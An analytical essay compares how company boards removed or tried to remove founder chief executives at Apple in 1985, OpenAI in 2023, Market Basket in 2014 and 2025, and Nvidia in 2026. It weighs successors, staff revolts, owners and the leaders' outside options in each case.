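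Taking away Jobs's authority in steps had mixed effects. By September Apple had managed for almost four months without him in an operating role, so his resignation alarmed few people. *Jobs' Departure Won't Affect Apple* (Eckhouse, 1985) cites a newsletter editor who said Apple's product plans were so settled that it would feel no effect for years. But the vague April resolution had given Jobs six weeks to organise against Sculley. And because he remained chairman, he could plan a new company and recruit for it while still on Apple's board.

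### Whether the board was right

Apple's dismissal of Steve Jobs stood for more than eleven years despite his popularity as a founder, which is good evidence that the board could enforce its decision. That doesn't show the decision was wise, and it is usually judged harshly. Weber (2010), in *John Sculley, Why I Fired Steve Jobs*, ranked it near publishers' rejection of the first Harry Potter book. He was writing two weeks after Apple had passed Microsoft to become the world's most valuable technology company.

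Most industry experts in 1985 thought the change in leadership was good for Apple or even crucial, according to *Whither Apple?* (Robbeloth, 1985). A Washington Post columnist disagreed, calling it a "potentially fatal blunder" to hand the company to a marketing man. Time magazine noted that Apple's shares rose by $1 on news of Jobs's resignation. That is weak evidence of how much investors valued Jobs, because he had already lost his operating role. The rise may reflect relief that the quarrel was over.

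In September Sculley told Pollack that the reorganisation had gone better than expected. Campbell said more bluntly that Apple had been without Jobs for almost four months and was "doing just fine". Both men were judging their own work, but some figures supported them. Sales to schools had picked up, and Apple forecast earnings of 20 to 25 cents a share for the quarter, when analysts had expected 10 cents at best. But a year earlier it had earned 50 cents. The company had also just cut a fifth of its staff and closed factories, which would have raised short-term profits whoever was in charge of the Macintosh.

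The next few years support the board's decision more clearly. Apple released the Macintosh II, with a colour display and room for other companies' expansion cards, which Jobs had resisted in the original machine. It later released the PowerBook, a laptop that competitors copied, and QuickTime video software. The television journalist Robert Cringely, whom Greelish quotes, described the years after Jobs's departure as Apple's most profitable.

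Desktop publishing, the Macintosh's great commercial success of those years, is hard to credit to Jobs or Sculley alone. Jobs had championed the idea, and Apple launched its laser printer while he ran the Macintosh division. Sculley thought the computers of early 1985 were too slow for it and that Apple had to rely on Apple II sales until faster machines were ready in 1986. If Sculley was right about the timing, Jobs was still right about the product. In *How John Sculley Remembers Steve Jobs* (Reisinger, 2016), Sculley said he never changed the principles Jobs had established at Apple.

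Apple's decline came later, and the people involved explain it differently. Sculley stepped down as chief executive in June 1993 after the share price crashed (Dormehl, 2025, *John Sculley steps down as Apple CEO*). Sculley says the board pushed him out for refusing to license the Macintosh's technology to other manufacturers. Rock says Sculley had done well for nine years and blames his commuting from New England. Jobs had been gone for almost eight years by then, so many other decisions could have caused the decline. Still, Pollack had warned in 1985 that problems might appear when Apple had to develop completely new products, and around 1989 Fortune found Apple planning products that were "less revolutionary and more evolutionary".

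In December 1996 Apple agreed to buy NeXT for $400 million because it needed a new operating system, and Jobs returned, reporting to the chief executive, Gil Amelio (Fortune, 2016). Amelio left the following July, and Jobs took charge of a company that one NeXT engineer remembered as "complete and utter chaos". The recovery that followed is the best evidence that Apple had lost someone exceptional, but it is much weaker evidence that he would have done the same in 1985.

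NeXT offers only a partial view of what Jobs might have done with a free hand at Apple, because it lacked Apple's money, dealers and customers. He insisted that its first computer be a perfect cube, and the paint alone cost as much as the whole case should have, according to the Computer History Museum's *Inside NeXT* (2026). NeXT eventually stopped making computers and laid off much of its hardware staff, but the software it had developed alongside them became the basis of Apple's later products. In the same source, three former colleagues said that Jobs had matured over those years and learned to trust other people, which they credited mostly to marriage and children. In his review of *Steve Jobs in Exile*, which appears in Tsai (2026), Jason Snell saw the failures as preparation for running Apple. On this view, the board helped to produce the leader it later needed by removing him, though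 no director could have planned on that.

Apple is only one case, and nobody can know how the company would have fared if the board had decided otherwise. The board also had several alternatives. The directors could have let Sculley go and backed Jobs, or left Jobs in charge of the Macintosh under closer supervision. They could have given him the research unit he had hinted in the spring that he might like to run. Even in September, they could have bought the 10 percent of NeXT that they were considering. That would have kept a tie to Jobs and his engineers during the eleven years before Apple paid $400 million to get them back.

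## Case report: OpenAI and Sam Altman, November 2023

Apple's directors took months to ease Steve Jobs out, and they already had a chief executive running the company. The directors of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and had agreed by the following Tuesday night to take him back. By then, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave.

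The fullest evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Several participants in the events of 2023 testified under oath, but none was neutral. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who voted for the dismissal and then changed sides, owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, now runs another AI company. Helen Toner had lost her seat on the board, and Satya Nadella's company, Microsoft, was a defendant.

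### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into the business, partly as credits for using its computers, but no investor, including Microsoft, could elect or remove a director. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it said that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. They would therefore lose no money of their own if the company's value collapsed.

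The directors could also act fast, because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of them remove any director in writing, without a meeting or warning. Boards usually need unanimous consent to act in writing.

Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board to six. Its members included Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three were independent directors: Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. He had thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He could now form a majority of four, but only if all three independent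 directors voted with him.

That majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the other three would have been one vote short of a majority.

At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to those directors, by self-deleting email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to shut down the discussions if he heard of them.

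### From the vote to the reversal

Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that the four directors signed the termination on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. Altman, who was in Las Vegas, learned of the decision on a video call around noon on Friday, minutes before it took effect.

The board told the public that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It expressed its "utmost confidence" in Murati and expected Brockman to step down as chair but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours. Three more people left the same day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). A memo to staff then ruled out "malfeasance", but employees still had to guess what Altman had been less than candid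 about.

Altman gathered advisers, including Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, at his house in San Francisco and planned his return. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. That weekend they also considered the opposite course and spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger. He was "very unhappy" with the idea and remembered Toner as the director who liked it most. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

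On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, wanted to rehire both men. The directors instead looked for someone else to run the company. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down. Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, accepted.

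In a statement that day, the board called its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on "this", apparently meaning the statement. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When she told him the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

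Dozens of employees announced their resignations when they heard about Shear. Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and it offered to hire everyone else. On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and about 745 of the 770 employees (97 percent) eventually signed, including Sutskever. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported on Monday morning, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that he had publicly expressed deep regret for his part in the dismissal.

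Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, and after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him. They had the legal right to keep Altman out for as long as they liked, but they gave in late on Tuesday 21 November, and on Wednesday he was chief executive again.

Altman did not get everything he wanted. He had insisted that every director who voted against him resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and Altman accepted an outside review of his conduct.

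### Why almost everyone signed

Many employees wanted Altman back. Hundreds posted hearts in his support, and many wrote online that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But the signatures are a poor measure of loyalty, because people who distrusted him signed too, including Murati and Sutskever. Murati had complained to him in writing in 2022 that his "constant panic" over projects and goals produced "chaos and churn". The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her as worrying about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever had written the case for dismissing him. The signers complained about the process, including the board's decision to replace Murati, and an employee could share that complaint without admiring Altman.

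Employees also had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they may wait years for a chance like this. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Thrive reportedly wanted him back, so even employees who cared nothing for him had this reason to want his return. Nobody has measured how many people signed because of the sale. Sutskever testified under oath that he had not been worried about his own equity, but his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth.

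The witnesses mostly talked about collapse. Sutskever testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report of the event, called this the clearest explanation of the episode so far.

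The fear that OpenAI would fall apart helped put it in danger. The company was not short of customers or products, and it would have fallen apart mainly because its staff left. As in the coordination game described earlier, each new signature on the letter gave the next employee more reason to expect others to leave. Murati added to that expectation when, as interim chief executive, she worked for Altman's return and put her name at the top of the letter. Her account is good evidence of what she believed that weekend, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if she had spent it defending the board.

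Some employees may have signed the letter out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an obvious motive to play down the letter, but her claim is plausible. Once several hundred people had signed and Altman looked likely to return, colleagues could easily have noticed the two dozen or so who held out.

The letter doesn't show how many people would actually have left, because the board gave in before anyone had to start work at Microsoft. But Brockman and several senior researchers had resigned before the letter, so the directors had good reason to take the threat seriously.

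### What moved the directors

Investors had no votes, but OpenAI would need their money. Thrive, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global reportedly pressed for Altman's return, and investors drew up a list of possible new directors. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them and that one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described all this as suggestions. The evidence that investors shaped the new board is stronger than the evidence that they forced the old one out.

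Microsoft's leverage went beyond money, because OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers and any new chief executive would have needed Nadella's cooperation. Yet the accounts of his testimony mention no threat to cut OpenAI off. They describe him offering jobs and assuring Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk.

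In California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, Nadella says he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees" because he feared they would leave en masse. If that was his aim, the job offer worked against it by making it much easier for staff to leave, though it also protected Microsoft if they did. The offer was believable because Microsoft had the computers ready, whereas a start-up would have had to find its own.

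A nonprofit board might care less about a walkout than an ordinary board would. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent, in even blunter words than these. Sutskever disagreed with her. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. If Murati was right, the threat to ruin the company put little pressure on them.

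Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She probably meant that the directors could accept the end of OpenAI but not its transfer to Microsoft. The work would at least have slowed if the staff had scattered, but if they had all moved to Microsoft, they would have continued it under Altman with no nonprofit board above them. Taking him back at least kept OpenAI under a nonprofit board.

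The evidence is strongest for this pressure, because a director who voted for the dismissal said under oath that it affected the board's thinking. Sutskever also linked his own reversal to Microsoft's offer and the threats to quit that followed.

### The case against Altman, and his answer

Toner testified that there was no single cause. The directors were worried about "a pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had given examples in 2024, saying that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

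Other witnesses supported parts of this. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that directors "voiced extreme concern" at the lack of communication about it. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. Murati swore that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her testimony matters because Sutskever's memo had described the same incident secondhand, and he later admitted that he had not known the facts himself.

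McCauley's reasons were much the same as Toner's. In a joint essay in The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety rules. They presented the dismissal as an attempt to save OpenAI's self-governance, and concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also has a fair complaint about the procedure, because Sutskever deliberately kept the memo from him and he could not answer it before the vote. Taylor, still OpenAI's chairman in 2026, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors, though Taylor got his seat through the settlement that restored Altman.

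The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review. In March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board that month with three new directors. This finding is narrower than an acquittal, though people often treat it as one. The old board could dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusted even if his conduct did not require dismissal, and WilmerHale accepted that the board had acted within its discretion. OpenAI published no full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Sutskever, whom they interviewed, said that he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity, though he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

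### Poor preparation or an unwinnable fight

One explanation of the reversal is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever, who voted for it, said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. At trial he added that the board had taken poor legal advice. He had been thinking for a year about removing Altman, but the board had done little to prepare for what would follow.

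The memo had gaps. Sutskever named several people the board might want to talk to, but he never spoke to many of those involved and recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. When a lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". According to Toner, the independent directors' conversations with Murati were also a significant factor in the decision.

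The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so he must have thought a mass walkout very unlikely. He was the only one of the four directors who worked at the company, and was probably best placed to persuade its researchers. But he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's employees. Meanwhile, Altman and his advisers were rallying support.

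The directors' choice of Murati as interim chief executive did the most damage. According to Toner, Murati would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while the directors were relying on her to do that. Toner said Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

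The board had not made sure it could rely on Altman's successor before it voted. Shear was in an even weaker position. Murati described him to Altman as a "rando twitch guy", and he had to win over a workforce that had started to resign before he arrived.

The board's thin public explanation also lost it allies outside the company. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the affair "amateur city". The directors may have said so little because much of their evidence came from Murati, and publishing it would have exposed the person they had just put in charge. They also told almost nobody before the vote. This kept Altman from organising against them, but they gave up the chance to test Murati's commitment, prepare Microsoft or line up a successor from outside.

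The rival explanation is that no amount of preparation would have been enough. The best evidence for it is that Murati and Sutskever signed the letter even though they knew the case against Altman better than any other employee. Murati had supplied much of that case, and the directors went through it with her again on Sunday night. If the people who had gathered the evidence would not stand by the dismissal, a longer press release would hardly have persuaded the rest of the staff, who would still have had shares to sell and jobs available at Microsoft. Nadella was firmly on Altman's side, so warning him early might only have started the campaign for Altman sooner.

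This argument is weaker than it looks. Sutskever changed sides because he expected the staff to leave, not because he had decided the charges were false, and Murati gave much the same reason. Their reversals therefore depended on what they expected everyone else to do, and the board could have influenced those expectations. If an interim chief executive had told the staff on Friday afternoon that she had raised the concerns herself and would stay, employees would have had a reason to doubt that everyone was leaving. At that point only a handful had resigned and Microsoft had made no public offer.

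The board's mistakes are well documented, but the claim that no board could have won rests on a guess about what better directors would have faced. A better-prepared board might well have held out through the weekend. After Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter, it's hard to see how any board could have upheld the dismissal without losing most of the company. OpenAI's structure left the directors very little room for error, and their mistakes had used it up by Sunday.

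The four directors could also have taken the less drastic step of removing Altman and Brockman from the board, keeping Altman as chief executive and ordering an outside review. The two sides agreed to similar terms five days later, but by then most of the directors who wanted the review had lost their seats. Altman might have resigned in protest and set off the same revolt. But an investigation would have been much easier to defend to employees than a dismissal that the directors gave no example to support.

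### Who can dismiss Altman now

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with shareholders that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept its oversight, and Microsoft was left with about 27 percent of the business, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

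The board of OpenAI Group can now dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, unless the company's own rules require more. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the Group's directors and can replace them, so if those directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could appoint others who would. In practice this power adds little, because the two boards had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect, and Altman sat on both.

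Microsoft's stake does not let it choose directors, and Altman has no block of votes like Musk's at SpaceX that he could use to keep his job. His position depends on whether the directors want to keep him and, if they don't, on whether enough of OpenAI's staff and investors would accept someone else.

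## Three more tests: Market Basket in 2014 and 2025, and Nvidia in 2026

OpenAI's employees never carried out their threat to leave, because the board gave in first. Employees of Market Basket, a New England chain of about ninety supermarkets, stopped work in 2014 after its board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, and he got his job back. In 2025 a different board dismissed him again, and he did not return. The two dismissals are easier to compare than those at Apple and OpenAI because they involve the same leader and the same business.

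Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit over the second dismissal, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. The Delaware judge, Laster (2026), drew on nearly 500 exhibits and eleven witnesses. The two sides agreed on many of the facts, but where they disagreed he mostly believed the directors.

### The 2014 walkout

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned Market Basket and had been suing each other since 1990. Each branch appointed two of the seven directors, and together they chose the other three. Arthur T. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. He ran the shops very well, but he saw little need for a board and told the directors in 2012 that "there's only one boss in the company."

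In June 2014 a relative who had usually sided with Demoulas switched to his cousins' branch of the family, which gave the cousins a majority of the shares. The cousins replaced two directors, and the new board majority fired Demoulas for refusing to give the board information or meet its members. He later admitted that he had not supplied what the directors asked for.

Most of the staff walked out. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, according to Boston 25 News, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. Some customers stayed away because they could not find fresh food, and others to support the workers. Bill Shea, a director and ally of Demoulas, recalled that all the stores eventually closed, though Boston 25 News describes them as open and nearly deserted. Market Basket lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt.

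In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy out their cousins. The protests lasted six weeks, and the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire joined the negotiations. In August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5 percent of the company for $1.6 billion, all of it borrowed, and Demoulas returned as chief executive.

The board that fired Demoulas never voted to take him back. It had the legal right to keep him out and the support of the majority owners, his cousins, but their shares were losing value every week of the walkout. They were in much the same position as the investor in Hart and Moore's model, who holds property that earns nothing until the other side cooperates. The cousins still got a good price, which valued the whole company at about $3.2 billion, so Demoulas and his sisters paid heavily for his return.

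Demoulas has always denied any part in the walkout. Laster did not believe him, because Demoulas had asked his top deputy more than once whether store managers would lock their doors if the cousins fired him. Laster compared him to Henry II, whose knights killed Thomas Becket without a direct order. If Laster is right, the walkout reflected the organising skill of Demoulas's deputies as well as his staff's affection for him.

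### How the second board prepared

The buyout left Demoulas with 28.4 percent of the shares and each sister with 20.4 percent. A trust for the siblings' children held most of the rest. The sisters had helped him regain his job, but he ran the company as before and shut them out of the business. The sisters could now choose the directors if they voted together. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three outsiders on the five-member board: Steve Collins, an investor, Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, and Michael Keyes, who worked in real estate.

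These directors had no complaint about how Demoulas ran the stores. In 2024 Collins wrote a report card that gave him an A for running the business, a B for payments to shareholders and a D for handling the family and the succession. That August the directors made five requests. They asked him for budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million, and presentations from department heads. They also asked him to stop celebrating the 2014 walkout and to help find a qualified successor instead of passing the job to his son or daughter.

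Laster found that Demoulas made no concrete progress on any of these. During a discussion of succession in January 2025, Demoulas pounded the table and asked each director in turn whether they would fire him. One of his sisters testified that he had said at an earlier meeting, "the best succession plan is no succession plan." Demoulas denied saying it, but Laster believed her.

The three directors then began to plan for his removal. Hachigian asked a close friend of one of the sisters whether he would serve as interim chief executive if needed. He and Collins also asked a recently retired Market Basket executive whether staff would walk out again. He doubted it. But in April they heard from two people that Demoulas's deputies were pressing store managers to choose sides. They also learned that he had paid employees a $15 million bonus in recognition of 2014 without telling the board.

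The directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and drafted suspension letters and press statements. They formed an executive committee without Shea, whom they expected to warn Demoulas. On 28 May they suspended Demoulas, his main deputies, his children and his brother-in-law, all with pay, while the board's lawyers investigated. Other executives ran the company.

Demoulas fought back through a spokesperson, whose firm set up a campaign website. The site published the private contact details of the directors and his sisters, and some of them received death threats. Two suspended deputies visited more than 25 company properties to rally the staff, until Market Basket obtained an injunction against them. In August the Boston Globe ran an opinion piece calling for a boycott, and the campaign promoted it.

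In September the investigators reported that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for another walkout if he lost his job. They had interviewed 24 current and former employees, several of whom confirmed that his deputies had encouraged a walkout. The investigators' law firm also advised the directors and later represented them at trial, so it was not neutral. But Demoulas and his lawyers never disputed the report's conclusions.

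On 9 September, after mediation failed, the directors dismissed him without cause and made the finance chief, Don Mulligan, interim chief executive. They filed Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025) at 10:37 that night, asking the Delaware court to confirm the dismissal.

### The ruling

By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that the board had the power to dismiss Demoulas and had followed the rules. His lawyers argued instead that the directors had acted in bad faith by dismissing him over a family quarrel rather than his management, according to Bloomberg Law's *Beloved New England Grocery Chain’s Family Feud Trial Winds Down* (2026).

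Laster ruled for the directors on 20 April 2026. He accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the company's results had nothing to do with his dismissal. But he held that directors may also consider a chief executive's resistance to oversight and relations with the main shareholders. He did criticize Hachigian for editing a set of minutes to make Demoulas look less flexible on succession than he had been.

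The judgment also makes surprise dismissals safer for boards. Some earlier Delaware cases had suggested that a board must warn a chief executive before voting to dismiss him if he is also a director and has rights he could use to block the vote. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) explains that Laster rejected any general duty to give such a warning. Directors don't have to disclose their plans to a colleague, as long as they do not actively deceive him.

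In June Demoulas decided not to appeal. His spokesperson told Boston 25 News that the dismissal was a coup and that the courts "overwhelmingly favor" boards. Her claim about the courts has some merit, because the court decided only whether the directors had acted lawfully and in good faith, not whether they had acted wisely. Within a week of the ruling, the board chose a president, Chuck Casassa, who joined Market Basket as a teenage bagger in 1976. Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026) reports that Mulligan would retire and that the board had not yet named a permanent chief executive.

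### Why 2025 did not repeat 2014

In 2014 Demoulas could end the fight by buying out his opponents. By 2025 his opponents were his sisters, who held 61 percent. Collins had valued the business at $4.8 billion or more, so their shares might have cost nearly $3 billion before accounting for debt. One sister had said she wanted a director who would think about the next fifty years, which suggests she was not about to sell. Employees could still have hurt the owners by walking out, but they had much less hope of replacing them.

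The board had also removed the likely organisers before dismissing Demoulas. As in the coordination game described earlier, each employee needs some reason to think the others will act. In 2014 Demoulas's deputies were still in their jobs and could provide one, but in 2025 they had to trespass to do so. Suspending Demoulas before dismissing him also helped, because by September the staff had watched the stores run without him for more than three months.

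The revolt the board was preparing for might have failed anyway. The retired executive had thought it would, and the deputies' summer tour of the stores did not start a general walkout. If most employees had already lost interest in another fight, the directors' planning deserves less of the credit.

Retail Brew's *As a beloved grocery CEO is ousted* (2025) cites shoppers who feared higher prices, many of whom suggested they would join a boycott. But in December, Salem News (2025) found 22 checkout lines busy at one of the chain's largest stores. The Maine Wire (2026) reported that Market Basket had again ranked highly in the research firm Dunnhumby's annual comparison of American grocers. Laster also found that the company was performing well, though as a private business it does not have to publish its sales.

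The 2014 boycott depended partly on the walkout. Once the drivers stopped delivering, shoppers gave up little by going elsewhere, because the shelves were bare. In 2025 the shelves were full and the prices low, so customers who boycotted the stores out of loyalty to Demoulas would have paid more for groceries every week.

Market Basket nearly failed in 2014 because people refused to work for it, supply it or shop there, and this made Demoulas look indispensable. But since May 2025 other managers have run the chain without him, apparently quite well. So most of the danger in 2014 came from the cost of a walkout (L in the earlier comparison), and much less from the gap between his skill and a successor's. His skill may matter more over a longer period, since he chose the sites for new stores and those choices take years to show results.

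### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang owned a much smaller share of his company than Demoulas did, but investors thought him much harder to replace. Nvidia's chips power most of the AI industry, and Huang had led the company since co-founding it in 1993. On 8 November 2026, after press reports about his conduct, the board's independent members announced an outside inquiry. The board met on 11 November to consider removing him. The next day, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive and director, effective immediately.

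Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief. The board also appointed Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, as Nvidia's first chair and began searching for a permanent chief executive.

Nvidia had no permanent successor ready. Huang had said publicly that he did not believe in succession planning (Randall, 2026, *Nvidia stock slides as board weighs exit for CEO Jensen Huang*), and the company had warned shareholders that it was "highly dependent" on its long-standing executives. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC, "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" and could not think who should make the company's decisions over the next ten years. But the board only needed someone to keep the company running on the day Huang left, and Kress could do that until it found a successor.

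The share price is a poor measure of Huang's value to Nvidia. Before trading opened on 12 November, with the board's decision still unknown, Nvidia's shares were down more than 6 percent. Just before 3 p.m., after the announcement, they were down 5.7 percent on the day and 27 percent over the month, according to Bomey's *Jensen Huang's implosion at Nvidia leaves trail of collateral damage* (2026). Several analysts had expected the shares to fall a further 20 percent if Huang was forced out.

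By then the news had been leaking for days, so the share price already reflected part of the cost of losing him. The same reports suggested that Nvidia might face legal trouble, which would have lowered the price even if he had stayed. AI shares had also fallen sharply across the market earlier in November. But on the morning of the 12th, shares in the rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom rose by 3 to 4 percent, so Nvidia's fall that day was probably specific to the company.

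On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than analysts had expected (Revell (2026), in *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we’ve got this' as company looks to future*). It also forecast that sales would grow by about 75 percent in its 2028 financial year. The shares rose more than 4 percent after hours. BNN Bloomberg's *‘Business as usual’* (2026) quotes a fund manager who concluded that "the AI story can be bigger than Jensen Huang." The results are not evidence of this, because the quarter ended before he left. The forecast is better evidence, but it concerns chips that Nvidia designed under him. As with Apple in 1985, losing the founder would mostly harm products that do not exist yet.

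Some employees wanted Huang back, as did Elon Musk and President Trump. The board ruled out his return the same day it published the results (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*). Huang held about 3.6 percent of the shares, too few to overrule the board. Musk had written that he would be "honored" to have Huang on his team, but Bomey thought any employer would find it hard to hire him before the investigations ended.

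Huang's case is a weaker test of a board's power than the others, because he resigned. The directors may have been ready to dismiss him, but they never had to do it by a public vote and defend that vote. Keeping him also looked risky, since lawmakers were threatening subpoenas. A board that wanted to remove an equally admired founder over strategy, with no inquiry under way, would probably meet much more resistance.

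### The five cases side by side

| Case | Successor in place | Staff response | Owners' stance | Leader's outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Yes: the chief executive was already in post | A few key people left; no revolt | Jobs's 11.3% could not replace the board | None in May; his own start-up by September | Held |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No: the interim chief wanted Altman back | 97% signed a threat to quit | No voting shareholders; investors wanted him back | Microsoft, which also offered to hire the staff | Reversed in five days |
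| Market Basket, 2014 | Nobody the staff would accept | Six-week walkout | Cousins with 50.5% backed the dismissal, then sold | Buying the company with his sisters | Reversed by the buyout |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Yes: other executives, then the finance chief | No general walkout | Sisters with 61% backed the board | No known job offer; kept his shares | Held; court upheld it |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Interim only: the finance chief | Some called for his return | Huang's 3.6% could not overrule the board | Interest from Musk, clouded by the investigations | Resigned; board refused to reinstate him |

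Only the two boards that lost faced a mass revolt, and only they lacked a successor whom the staff would accept, so we cannot tell from these cases which factor mattered more. The factors also affect each other, because employees are more likely to revolt when they dislike the replacement, and a replacement is more likely to waver when employees revolt. Support from the owners was clearly not enough on its own, since the cousins at Market Basket held a majority and still lost.

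With so few cases, a pattern can also arise by chance. There are ten ways to pick two cases out of five, so a factor that has no influence but is present in exactly two cases has a one in ten chance of matching the two reversals. Someone who checks four such factors has about a one in three chance of finding at least one match.

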